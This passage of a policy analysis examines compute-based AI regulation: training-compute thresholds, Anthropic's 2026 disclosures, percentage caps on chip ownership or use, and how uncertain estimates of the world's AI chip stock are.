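At the sixfold rate, the line would now be more than 200 times lower than in 2023. Training a model at that line would cost under $300,000 at the prices assumed above, compared with $140 million three years earlier. Even at the twofold rate it would cost less than $8 million.

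### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much compute went into the newest models because the leading laboratories kept the figures secret. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many had used far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays his clarification that these totals include reinforcement learning.

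The same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, also covers Kaplan's explanation of the compute figures, which is that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning all need it.

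"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic has not given a figure for each model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with the largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute and has now lowered that guess to 25,000.

Nesov also illustrates how the compute needed for a given capability can fall to the threshold. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods that became available during 2026 are three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but a threefold gain is well within the range of the published estimates.

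Under California's law, one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but most of its 2026 models would not need the reports required for frontier models. A rival that reached the same capabilities without crossing that threshold would have no duties under the law.

### Where the computing goes now

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to a 2025 essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Since then, developers have moved much of their computing to other activities. The essay argues that this shift is harder for a law to deal with than improvements in pre-training alone, which legislators could handle by updating the threshold from time to time.

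An operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one used for pre-training. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional training in step-by-step reasoning, which took perhaps less than a tenth of the original compute, according to the essay. This training, along with more time to think about each question, raised scores from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. By the essay's estimate, using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

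Anthropic's figures, as reported by 机器之心, show a similar pattern. GPT-4o and its successor o3 have almost the same pre-training loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores only 137. Although these figures are about loss, not compute, they show that a measure of pre-training alone can miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training compute therefore looks much harder to defend than it did in 2024.

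Counting reinforcement learning, as the American state laws do, solves part of the problem. The essay reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it could soon have made up most of the total and pushed some models over the threshold. But the totals McCandlish described already include reinforcement learning, and most of them are still below 10^26.

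Compute used to prepare for training is harder to assign to a particular model. In what the essay calls an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by a stronger model, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Developers also train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the essay notes that existing rules don't count this compute. Distillation can leave far more compute uncounted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated while using 3% of the original training compute.

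Other improvements come after training ends. A model can spend longer on each question, search the web, or run code and correct its own mistakes. The essay's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives a Claude model access to tools and databases and makes it a much better programmer without further training. A training threshold can't measure this improvement, however low or well defined it is.

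Like Heim and Koessler, the essay describes compute thresholds as useful for a first filter, because the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers who spend the most on compute. It also suggests regulating whole organizations, which would avoid having to decide which operations belong to which model.

### 10^25 or 10^26

Anthropic wants to lower the American threshold to match the European one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on McCandlish's statement, says Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's law, and has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers since June 2026. McCandlish argued that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models, and that regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

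Readers may suspect that Anthropic wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford. McCandlish replies that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between the two thresholds. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out the suspicion, because Anthropic can also pay for compliance more easily than a start-up can.

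David Sacks makes that objection. In an October post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) excerpts, he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes reports that he added in late November that 10^25 operations is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models.

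Anthropic's disclosure, four days after those remarks, weakens the comparison with 10^27. If some frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations, they are less than ten times above a threshold of 10^25. But Sacks has a good case about the number of companies. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 and only 24 above 10^26. On the cost figures above, a run of 10^25 operations now costs about $6 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

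The number of start-ups with new duties would depend on the law's other tests. Anthropic's proposal covers large developers, so a revenue test could exempt most start-ups until they grew, which is perhaps why Sacks wrote "eventually".

A more radical objection is that legislators should abandon compute thresholds altogether. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP, a developer could do so without exceeding 10^25 a year or two later. Cutting the threshold tenfold would offset only about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring more ordinary models under the law.

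Compute lines give small developers certainty, since a company with a modest budget knows it is far below the line. If the law instead covered every model with dangerous capabilities, a small developer might have to pay for tests just to learn that it was exempt. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and it would be weaker with a line at 10^25 FLOP than with one at 10^26.

### Why moving the number cannot fix both errors

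Suppose a wealthy latecomer uses outdated methods and 3 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model, while a more skillful laboratory uses 6 × 10^25 to train one of the best models in the world. A threshold of 10^26 covers the mediocre model and misses the excellent one. Raising it to 10^27 exempts both, along with any other models between the old threshold and the new one. Lowering it to 10^25 covers both, but also dozens of other ordinary models. No threshold can cover the excellent model without also covering the mediocre one, because the mediocre one used more compute.

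The two errors also grow in opposite directions. Legislators would have to raise the threshold about as fast as the largest training runs grow, four- to fivefold a year, to keep the number of covered models roughly constant. They would have to cut it to about a sixth of its value each year, on Ho and colleagues' central estimate, to keep covering the same level of capability. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to be at least 4 × 10^26 to meet the first goal and about 1.7 × 10^25 to meet the second, a gap of more than twentyfold.

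Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what the law is for. If it is meant to address a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because the ability is just as dangerous in a model trained with less compute. If it is meant to address new abilities that nobody has studied yet, regulators should concentrate on the most advanced models. A threshold that rises with the largest training runs then makes more sense, although it would still miss efficient models like the ones Anthropic described.

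The choice of threshold also depends on the duties it triggers. Asking a few dozen more developers to notify a regulator is a small burden compared with overlooking one of the most capable models in the world, so 10^25 seems the better choice for a duty that light. Sacks's objection is stronger against yearly outside audits, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one.

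## How a percentage cap works

Under a percentage cap on computing capacity, the amount a company may own rises and falls with the industry's total. A legislature therefore doesn't have to keep changing the cap as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, as it would with a fixed number. But each company's legal limit depends on how much capacity every other company in the world owns.

### The formula

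Let C be one company's capacity and R the capacity of everyone else in the world, both in H100-equivalents. The world total is C + R, so the company's share is C ÷ (C + R). A share cap sets a maximum, k, for this fraction:

C ÷ (C + R) ≤ k

The company's own chips are part of the world total, so buying a new chip raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction. To find out how much the company may hold, multiply both sides by C + R and collect the terms in C:

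C × (1 − k) ≤ k × R, and therefore C ≤ R × k ÷ (1 − k)

At a cap of 10%, k ÷ (1 − k) is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so the company may hold at most one ninth as much compute as everyone else combined.

| Cap | Limit as a fraction of everyone else's capacity | Limit if everyone else has 18 million H100-equivalents | Fewest possible holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.95 million | 20 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 2 million | 10 |
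| 15% | 3/17 | 3.2 million | 7 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 6 million | 4 |

The number of chips the company can add also depends on where it gets them. Suppose it has 1 million H100-equivalents in a world of 20 million, under a 10% cap. If it buys newly made chips, everyone else still has 19 million, and it can add 1.11 million before it holds 10% of the larger total. If it buys used chips from other owners, the total stays at 20 million, and it can add only 1 million.

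### What follows from the formula

If everyone else's capacity triples, the limit triples too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, a company limited to 2 million H100-equivalents one year could have 6 million the next.

A percentage cap doesn't limit how much computing exists or how large a model anyone may train. If a company could train one model on 2 million H100s at 40% of their peak speed, it would pass 10^26 operations in about 35 hours.

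Once a company reaches the cap, its computing power can grow only as fast as everyone else's combined. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a company's computing power quadruples each year while the world total triples, its share grows by a third each year and doubles in about two and a half years. A cap well above such a company's share when it becomes law could soon force the company to slow down.

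A company can also break the rule without buying anything. Suppose it has exactly 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and other owners then scrap 2 million worth of old chips. Its share rises to 11.1%, and its limit falls to one ninth of 16 million, or 1.78 million. It is now 220,000 over, although its own data centers haven't changed at all. (A corrected estimate of the world total could have the same effect.)

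The shares of all holders must add up to 100%, so a 10% cap requires at least ten holders, and ten are enough only if each holds exactly 10%. With only nine, some chips would have no lawful owner. If the four largest companies each held 10%, the remaining 60% would have to belong to at least six others.

### Whom a cap would catch

Epoch AI publishes separate estimates for the companies that own AI chips and the developers that use them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. A Network World article reposted on longform.social lists Epoch's figures for the next four owners.

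The medians for users come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table divides the owners' figures by the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by then, and the users' figures by 16 million, Epoch's reference estimate of how many were running.

| | Capacity, million H100-equivalents | Share | 10% cap | 15% cap | 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners** | | | | | |
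| Google | about 5 | 25% | Over | Over | Too close to call |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | Over | Over | Under |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12–13% | Over | Under | Under |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% | Slightly over | Under | Under |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | Under | Under | Under |
| **Users** | | | | | |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | Slightly over | Under | Under |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | Too close to call | Under | Under |
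| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | Under | Under | Under |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% | Under | Under | Under |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% | Under | Under | Under |

To comply with a 10% cap on owners by selling chips, Google would have had to sell 3 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft about 1.5 million, Amazon 500,000 and Meta 250,000. Together, that is more than a quarter of the world's AI compute. A 25% cap might not have affected any owner.

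OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear among the owners because they rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies. A cap on owners therefore wouldn't restrict two of the most important AI developers. If the cap applied to users instead, the biggest cloud companies would escape it by renting most of their chips to others.

The user figures are also much less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6% to 16% of the running total. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the running total falls to 12 million, and OpenAI's share rises from 11% to almost 15%.

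The table also treats DeepMind as a separate company from Google. A law would more likely count the whole corporate group, as the American state laws do when they add up affiliates' revenue. According to Epoch AI, about half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business. The other half would be about 2 million of the 16 million running H100-equivalents, or 12%, which would put Google over a 10% cap on users as well. Meta has no cloud business, so the law would presumably count all its chips as its own use, including those used to select what people see on Instagram.

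A cap on each country's share would mostly restrict the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing and all Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad. If the law assigned chips to the country where their owner is headquartered, only the United States would exceed a cap set anywhere between 25% and 70%. China would also exceed a 5% cap.

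### Owner or user

Whether a cap should count the chips a company owns or the chips it uses depends on what power the law is meant to limit. An owner can refuse to renew a lease, raise the price, or favor its own AI laboratory, while a user decides what models the chips train and run. If the worry is that one company could build an AI system far beyond everyone else's, use matters more.

A company's share under a percentage cap can depend on whether the cap counts compute by owner or by user. In 2026, xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal leaves both companies' shares unchanged under an owner cap, but under a user cap it moves almost 2% of the world's running capacity from xAI to Anthropic. On the end-2025 figures, Anthropic's share would rise from about 7% to just over 9%.

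A law that caps compute by user also has to define use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and OpenAI receives some of the revenue but doesn't control the hardware. Epoch AI excludes this compute from OpenAI's total and estimates that including it would raise the total by about 25%, or 50% at most. A 50% increase would give OpenAI about 16% of running capacity, which is over a 15% cap.

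Ownership can also be hard to determine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a technology company may own a data center jointly with its developer or with outside investors, often through a joint venture or a company set up for the purpose. Epoch assigns such chips informally, which is adequate for research. A legislature would need a strict test of control, since a company over the cap would have an incentive to put its next data center in someone else's name.

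The law could count both, so that a company's share includes every chip it owns or uses. This closes the gap between the two rules, but it counts many chips twice, once for the owner and once for the user, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Legislators would have to set a higher percentage to keep the cap equally strict.

### What else a law would have to settle

A cap can apply to everything a company holds or only to what it buys from now on. As an example of the second kind, suppose Google has 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, the world total triples to 60 million in a year, and no buyer may take more than 10% of the 40 million new ones. Google could buy 4 million, which would bring it to 9 million. Its share would fall from 25% to 15% without it selling any chips. The share falls this much only when the industry is growing fast. If the world total grew by a fifth,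 the same rule would reduce Google's share only to 22.5%.

Legislators could also apply the cap only to mergers. A company could not take over a rival if their combined share exceeded k, but it could buy as many new chips as it liked. In *Compute and Antitrust*, which covers merger control among other areas, Belfield argues that competition lawyers have paid too little attention to computing, although it has advantages as a unit of regulation, both for detecting problems and for designing remedies.

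A merger cap would be most useful in a slump. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The cap would do much less in a boom. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the five biggest American owners raised their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. They did so mostly by buying new hardware, which a merger cap would allow. It would probably also allow the lease of Colossus 1, since neither company took over the other.

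A percentage cap also needs a rule for companies that exceed it. They could be required to sell chips, lease them out, or stop buying until other companies catch up.

- **Selling** works quickly under an owner cap, because it reduces the company's holdings and increases everyone else's. Under a user cap, it achieves nothing if the company then rents the same chips back.
- **Leasing out** has the opposite problem. It works under a user cap but has no effect under an owner cap.
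- **Stopping purchases** is the mildest remedy. If Google had bought nothing after 2025, it would have fallen to 10% once everyone else's holdings tripled from 15 million to 45 million. But Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could then have held no more than 5 million each, so the smaller owners would have had to grow from 6.75 million to 30 million, more than fourfold.

It seems reasonable for the remedy to depend on why a company exceeded the cap. A company that exceeded it by buying chips could have to sell some. If its share rose because others scrapped their chips, it has done nothing wrong, and a pause in buying should be enough.

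Someone also has to know where the limit is. *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, raised this problem about an American plan to cap the computing power that individual countries could import. ITIF objected that a seller couldn't know whether its next shipment would put a country over the cap unless a government office reviewed and added up every sale in the industry, including those by foreign firms. A company under a share cap would at least know its own holdings, but not the world total. The obvious solution is for a regulator to publish an official total, say once a quarter, and let companies rely on it until the next one comes out. That makes the law workable, though only as accurate as the official total.

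### Who has proposed one

No law appears to contain a share cap on AI computing, and published proposals are scarce. The clearest comes from Greg Jensen, who suggested that governments could limit how much computing one company may hold but gave no percentage. According to 杨, Jensen argues that computing has become indispensable for training and running AI models, while a very small number of owners hold a growing share of it.

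Jensen's more specific idea, extra supervision for companies with more than 5% of American or world computing, would cover more companies than any cap in the table. It would apply to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, with Oracle right at the threshold. If regulators counted companies by the computing they use, it would cover OpenAI and Anthropic too. An American company with nearly all its chips at home would reach 5% of American computing before 5% of world computing, because the American total is smaller.

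Jensen's firm, Bridgewater, has a stake in the outcome, though this doesn't tell us whether the proposal is good. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* reports that Bridgewater acknowledged its proposed taxes and rules would apply to Bridgewater itself, and that observers said a smoother adoption of AI could help its investments.

The survey *LLM Harms* (2025) attributes the idea of "compute quotas", modeled on radio spectrum limits, to antitrust scholars, but the two works it cites don't seem to support this. Judging by their titles, one is about AI and spatial injustice in cities and the other is about language models in clinical decisions.

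"Compute cap" is also a misleading search term. Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, for instance, uses it for the absolute ceiling in his draft treaty with Miotti.

The closest thing to a percentage cap in American law was part of the AI diffusion rule, an export regulation that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, a company with a special authorization to ship chips abroad could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power in middle-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. The middle tier included most of the world outside America's close allies and its adversaries.

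Those percentages were shares of the company's own total, so the rule limited where a company kept its chips but not how many it owned. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### The case for a cap

The argument in principle for a share cap is that society should limit a company's power before the company abuses it. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that several layers of the AI industry are highly concentrated, and that this harms the economy, politics and national security. They expect competition rules that apply in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. A share cap is one such rule, but there are many milder ones, and their argument doesn't show that a cap is the best of them.

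An alternative to a cap is to let the big owners keep their chips but regulate how they treat customers. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) points to nondiscrimination rules, which governments have used against monopolies over other critical infrastructure. Such a rule might require a cloud company to rent chips to rival AI laboratories on the same terms as it gives its own. This would address unfair prices and refusals to supply, but the owner could still be enormously powerful, so anyone mainly concerned about political power will probably still want a cap.

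A percentage cap also works better than a fixed threshold when algorithms improve. If everyone's methods become three times as efficient, every company gets three times as much from its chips and their relative positions stay the same. The cap loses this advantage if only one company improves. A company with 10% of the world's chips and methods three times as efficient as everyone else's would have the equivalent of 25%, because its chips would do the work of 30 against the others' 90.

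### Objections

Many people will object that a cap punishes success. Competition law doesn't usually forbid a company to be big, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, notes that market leaders can often legally earn monopoly profits from their innovations. Anthropic's growth supports the objection. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, because customers wanted its models. Under a 10% user cap at the end of 2025, it could have expanded by about 38% before having to wait for the rest of the world to grow.

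Defenders of the cap reply that it isn't a punishment. A company with great power over other people is a concern however fairly it gained that power, and a capped company may still raise its prices, improve its algorithms and grow along with the industry. But some customers would have to use a product they like less.

A related complaint is that a cap would slow useful work. The largest owners pay for much of the current construction, and Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If the largest owners had to stop buying, smaller companies might lack the money to replace them, and manufacturers would make fewer chips. But the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026, which suggests that many other customers want chips. Those customers would make some of the purchases that the largest owners gave up, and nobody has good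 evidence on how many would be lost.

The effect on research would probably be small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past improvements in algorithms developers could have made under various absolute limits on computing, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. One of the limits it considers is five H100s per actor, whereas a 10% share cap would allow around 2 million. A cap would hurt companies more by limiting the computing they need to serve customers, which the paper barely addresses.

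One objection to a percentage cap is that it rewards a company for increasing the world's total AI compute. Under a 10% cap, a company at its limit may add one chip for every nine that others add, so it gains from helping them buy more. Google, which designs its own AI chips, could sell 900,000 H100-equivalents to other companies and then keep another 100,000. It might also lobby for government data centers or lend money to start-ups to build their own.

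A company at a 10% cap can add a chip only if others add nine, so it has an incentive to increase the number of chips in other hands. Someone who worries about concentration would see this as the rule working as intended, but it is a serious defect for someone who wants less AI computing in the world. The incentive is fairly weak at 10% and gets stronger as the cap gets looser. At 25%, others need to add only three chips for each one the company adds.

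## The world total and how uncertain it is

Nobody counts the world's AI computing capacity directly, so a regulator enforcing a share cap would have to rely on an estimate. Chipmakers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, and few owners disclose how many they run. The fullest public estimate is probably Epoch AI's, which puts the combined capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

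Estimating the number of working chips from company accounts takes several steps. The table gives the rough size of the error at each step, as a percentage of the 20 million where possible.

| Step | Main sources | Rough size of the error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips sold | Company accounts, price estimates | About 1.5-fold for most single estimates | Either way |
| Add smaller chipmakers | Industry estimates | Under 10% | Total too low without them |
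| Convert to H100-equivalents | Manufacturers' specifications | Small for most chips, severalfold for a few | Either way |
| Allow for installation | Cloud companies' disclosures | 20% to 40% | Total too high without it |
| Remove retired chips | Assumed lifespans | 8% at most | Total too high without it |
| Include chips made in China | Analysts, company reports | About 2% | Either way |
| Locate smuggled chips | Indictments, news reports, customs data | 1% to 8% | Total unaffected, but chips assigned to the wrong owners |

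### Counting the chips sold

Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else and reports its revenue from data-center computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each part by an average price to estimate how many were sold. In the year to January 2025 the revenue was $102.3 billion. If all of it had come from H100s, Nvidia would have sold 4.1 million at $25,000 each or 3.2 million at $32,000. Both prices are within Epoch's range for 2024.

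Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed some actual numbers. By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million of its newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so if Huang is right, the model's total was about 850,000 H100-equivalents too low, or 4% of the world's stock. (Huang's slide actually showed 6 million Blackwells, because each contains two pieces of silicon and Huang counts both. A law that counts chips would have to define a chip.)

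Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was about $20 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about $12 billion of this was Google's spending on TPUs. Epoch estimates the price of a TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin, which gives $12,000 for the newest model. One research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50% more chips.

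Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was much too high. In January 2026 Epoch put the number at 2.5 million, and said in a note to its quarterly data that it was relatively confident shipments had exceeded 2 million. In early February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The difference equals about 730,000 H100-equivalents. That is under 4% of the world total, but Amazon's holdings are only about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so an error like this matters far more for one company's share than for the total.

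Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. The world total should be more accurate than these individual estimates, because an overestimate for Google can offset an underestimate for Amazon. But Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so an error in the price used for its chips would still change the total a lot.

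The count leaves out AI chips from Microsoft, Meta, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the chips it doesn't track make up less than 10% of world capacity. The count also leaves out gaming chips, some of which can do small AI jobs.

A separate Epoch AI model checks estimates of chip volumes by calculating roughly how many silicon wafers, how much advanced packaging and how much high-speed memory each chipmaker needed, and comparing this with what suppliers could provide. If the estimated chips would have needed more memory than the world produced, the estimate must be too high. Leftover memory is weaker evidence that the estimate is too low, because the memory may be in storage.

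### Converting different chips to one unit

Epoch AI converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. It uses 8-bit speed because developers now widely use 8-bit arithmetic. The choice of precision usually makes no difference, since most chips, like the H100, double their speed when the precision halves.

One exception is the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon. According to public reports, it performs 345 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and 512 trillion at 8-bit, compared with 312 trillion and 624 trillion for Nvidia's A100. That makes it 11% faster than the A100 at 16-bit and 18% slower at 8-bit.

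A Siyuan 590 is worth 0.26 H100-equivalents by its 8-bit speed and about 0.35 by its 16-bit speed. Cambricon sold only about 110,000 of them in 2025, so the choice of speed changes the world total by around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is negligible. But a company that owned only these chips would have a third more capacity under a 16-bit rule than under an 8-bit one.

Memory and networking can change the ranking much more. According to IFP, an American think tank, Nvidia designed the H20, a downgraded chip, to comply with US export limits. Those limits depend mainly on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed and kept its memory fast. The table compares the H20 with an 80-gigabyte A100, using Epoch's conversions and Nvidia's specifications.

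| | A100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, by 8-bit operations | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 2.0 TB a second | 4.0 TB a second |
| Speed of the link to other chips | 600 GB a second | 900 GB a second |

One A100 equals two H20s in operations per second. But a chip generating text must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 can easily be the better chip for that work.

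The choice of measure affects China's share. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported H20s equivalent to around 220,000 H100s before the United States banned their export in April 2025. At 0.15 H100-equivalents each, that is about 1.5 million chips. An H100 reads memory at 3.35 TB a second, so by memory bandwidth the same chips would count as about 1.75 million H100s, eight times as many.

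The choice of unit also affects how fast the world total grows. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how well chips run finished models, accounting for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company that held 10% of world capacity by both measures at the start of that year and bought no chips would have ended it with 3.8% by the 8-bit measure and 2.2% by the index.

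The index is probably a better guide to what a chip is worth to a company with many customers. For a law, though, operations per second have the advantage that manufacturers publish them for nearly every chip, so a company can easily work out its own capacity.

### From sold chips to working chips

Nvidia and Broadcom record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may only assemble servers for somebody else. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for the time the assembler takes. The final owner then has to install the servers, which can take weeks or months. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it started earning money from a chip about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this delay to weeks.

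If the whole delay between a chip's sale and its use is one quarter, the chips working at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million H100-equivalents were working.

The delay matters a lot because the industry is growing fast. If sales were steady and chips lasted five years, the newest quarter's sales would make up 5% of all existing chips. In the last quarter of 2025, they made up about 20%.

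Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from the world total. It thinks AI chips probably last three to six years, so owners may already have scrapped some from 2022. But its median quarterly estimates for Nvidia's and Google's chips add up to only about 280,000 H100-equivalents for 2022 and 1.3 million for 2023. Even if owners had scrapped all of those by the end of 2025, the world total would have been just 8% lower. Retirements will matter more if sales growth slows, because old chips will then make up more of the stock.

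### Chips in China

Estimates of Huawei's sales of Ascend AI chips in 2025 range from 200,000, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, and gives more weight to SemiAnalysis's much more detailed estimate. On that basis, Huawei sold 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 180,000 in 2024.

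Cambricon adds about 35,000 over the two years, so the two companies' chips come to just under 4% of the world total. If the Commerce Department was right and all 200,000 chips were Huawei's better model, Epoch's total is about 380,000 H100-equivalents too high, or 2%. There may also be errors that make the total too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for China's AI computing clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

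The 20 million should already include smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia has to sell a chip before anyone can divert it to China. Adding a separate estimate of smuggled chips would count them twice. Smuggling affects a company's or country's share of the chips, but not the total.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways and blended the results. One estimate started with the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000. The blended median is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling comes to light. Epoch's range for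 that fraction is 10% to 80%.

Customs records suggest that the amount of smuggled chips is large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on this one route.

Including the smuggled chips raises the share held by Chinese companies from just over 5% to nearly 9% (7% to 13% across the interval). Epoch's import data, which rely on customs records and China's own production, suggest that about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted over 500 systems from public data and found 15% of their computing power in China. Whether China would exceed a 10% cap on countries therefore depends on the method. The United States would exceed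 it by any of these methods, with 72% in the import data and 75% in the supercomputer count.

### A check from electricity

Chips use electricity whether or not they appear in anyone's accounts, so power use offers a separate check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents, and the power those chips could draw at over 10 gigawatts. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double the power a site needs. Each H100-equivalent therefore takes about 1.3 kilowatts, which gives:

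- 12 million H100-equivalents: 16 gigawatts
- 16 million: 21 gigawatts
- 20 million: 27 gigawatts

In July 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the world's AI power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use. The total is therefore very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, but this check is too coarse to distinguish 16 million from 20 million.

Better power data would be of limited help, because it can be unclear what a power figure covers. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, assuming that the figure covered only computing equipment. If it covered whole sites, the estimate would be up to 30% lower. Proportionally, that is a bigger difference than the one between 16 million and 20 million.

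The conversion also changes every year as chips become more efficient. Based on figures in Epoch AI's explorer of AI chip users, a gigawatt at OpenAI supported about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 900,000 two years later. A regulator who still used the 2023 rate at the end of 2025 would have underestimated OpenAI's capacity by almost half.

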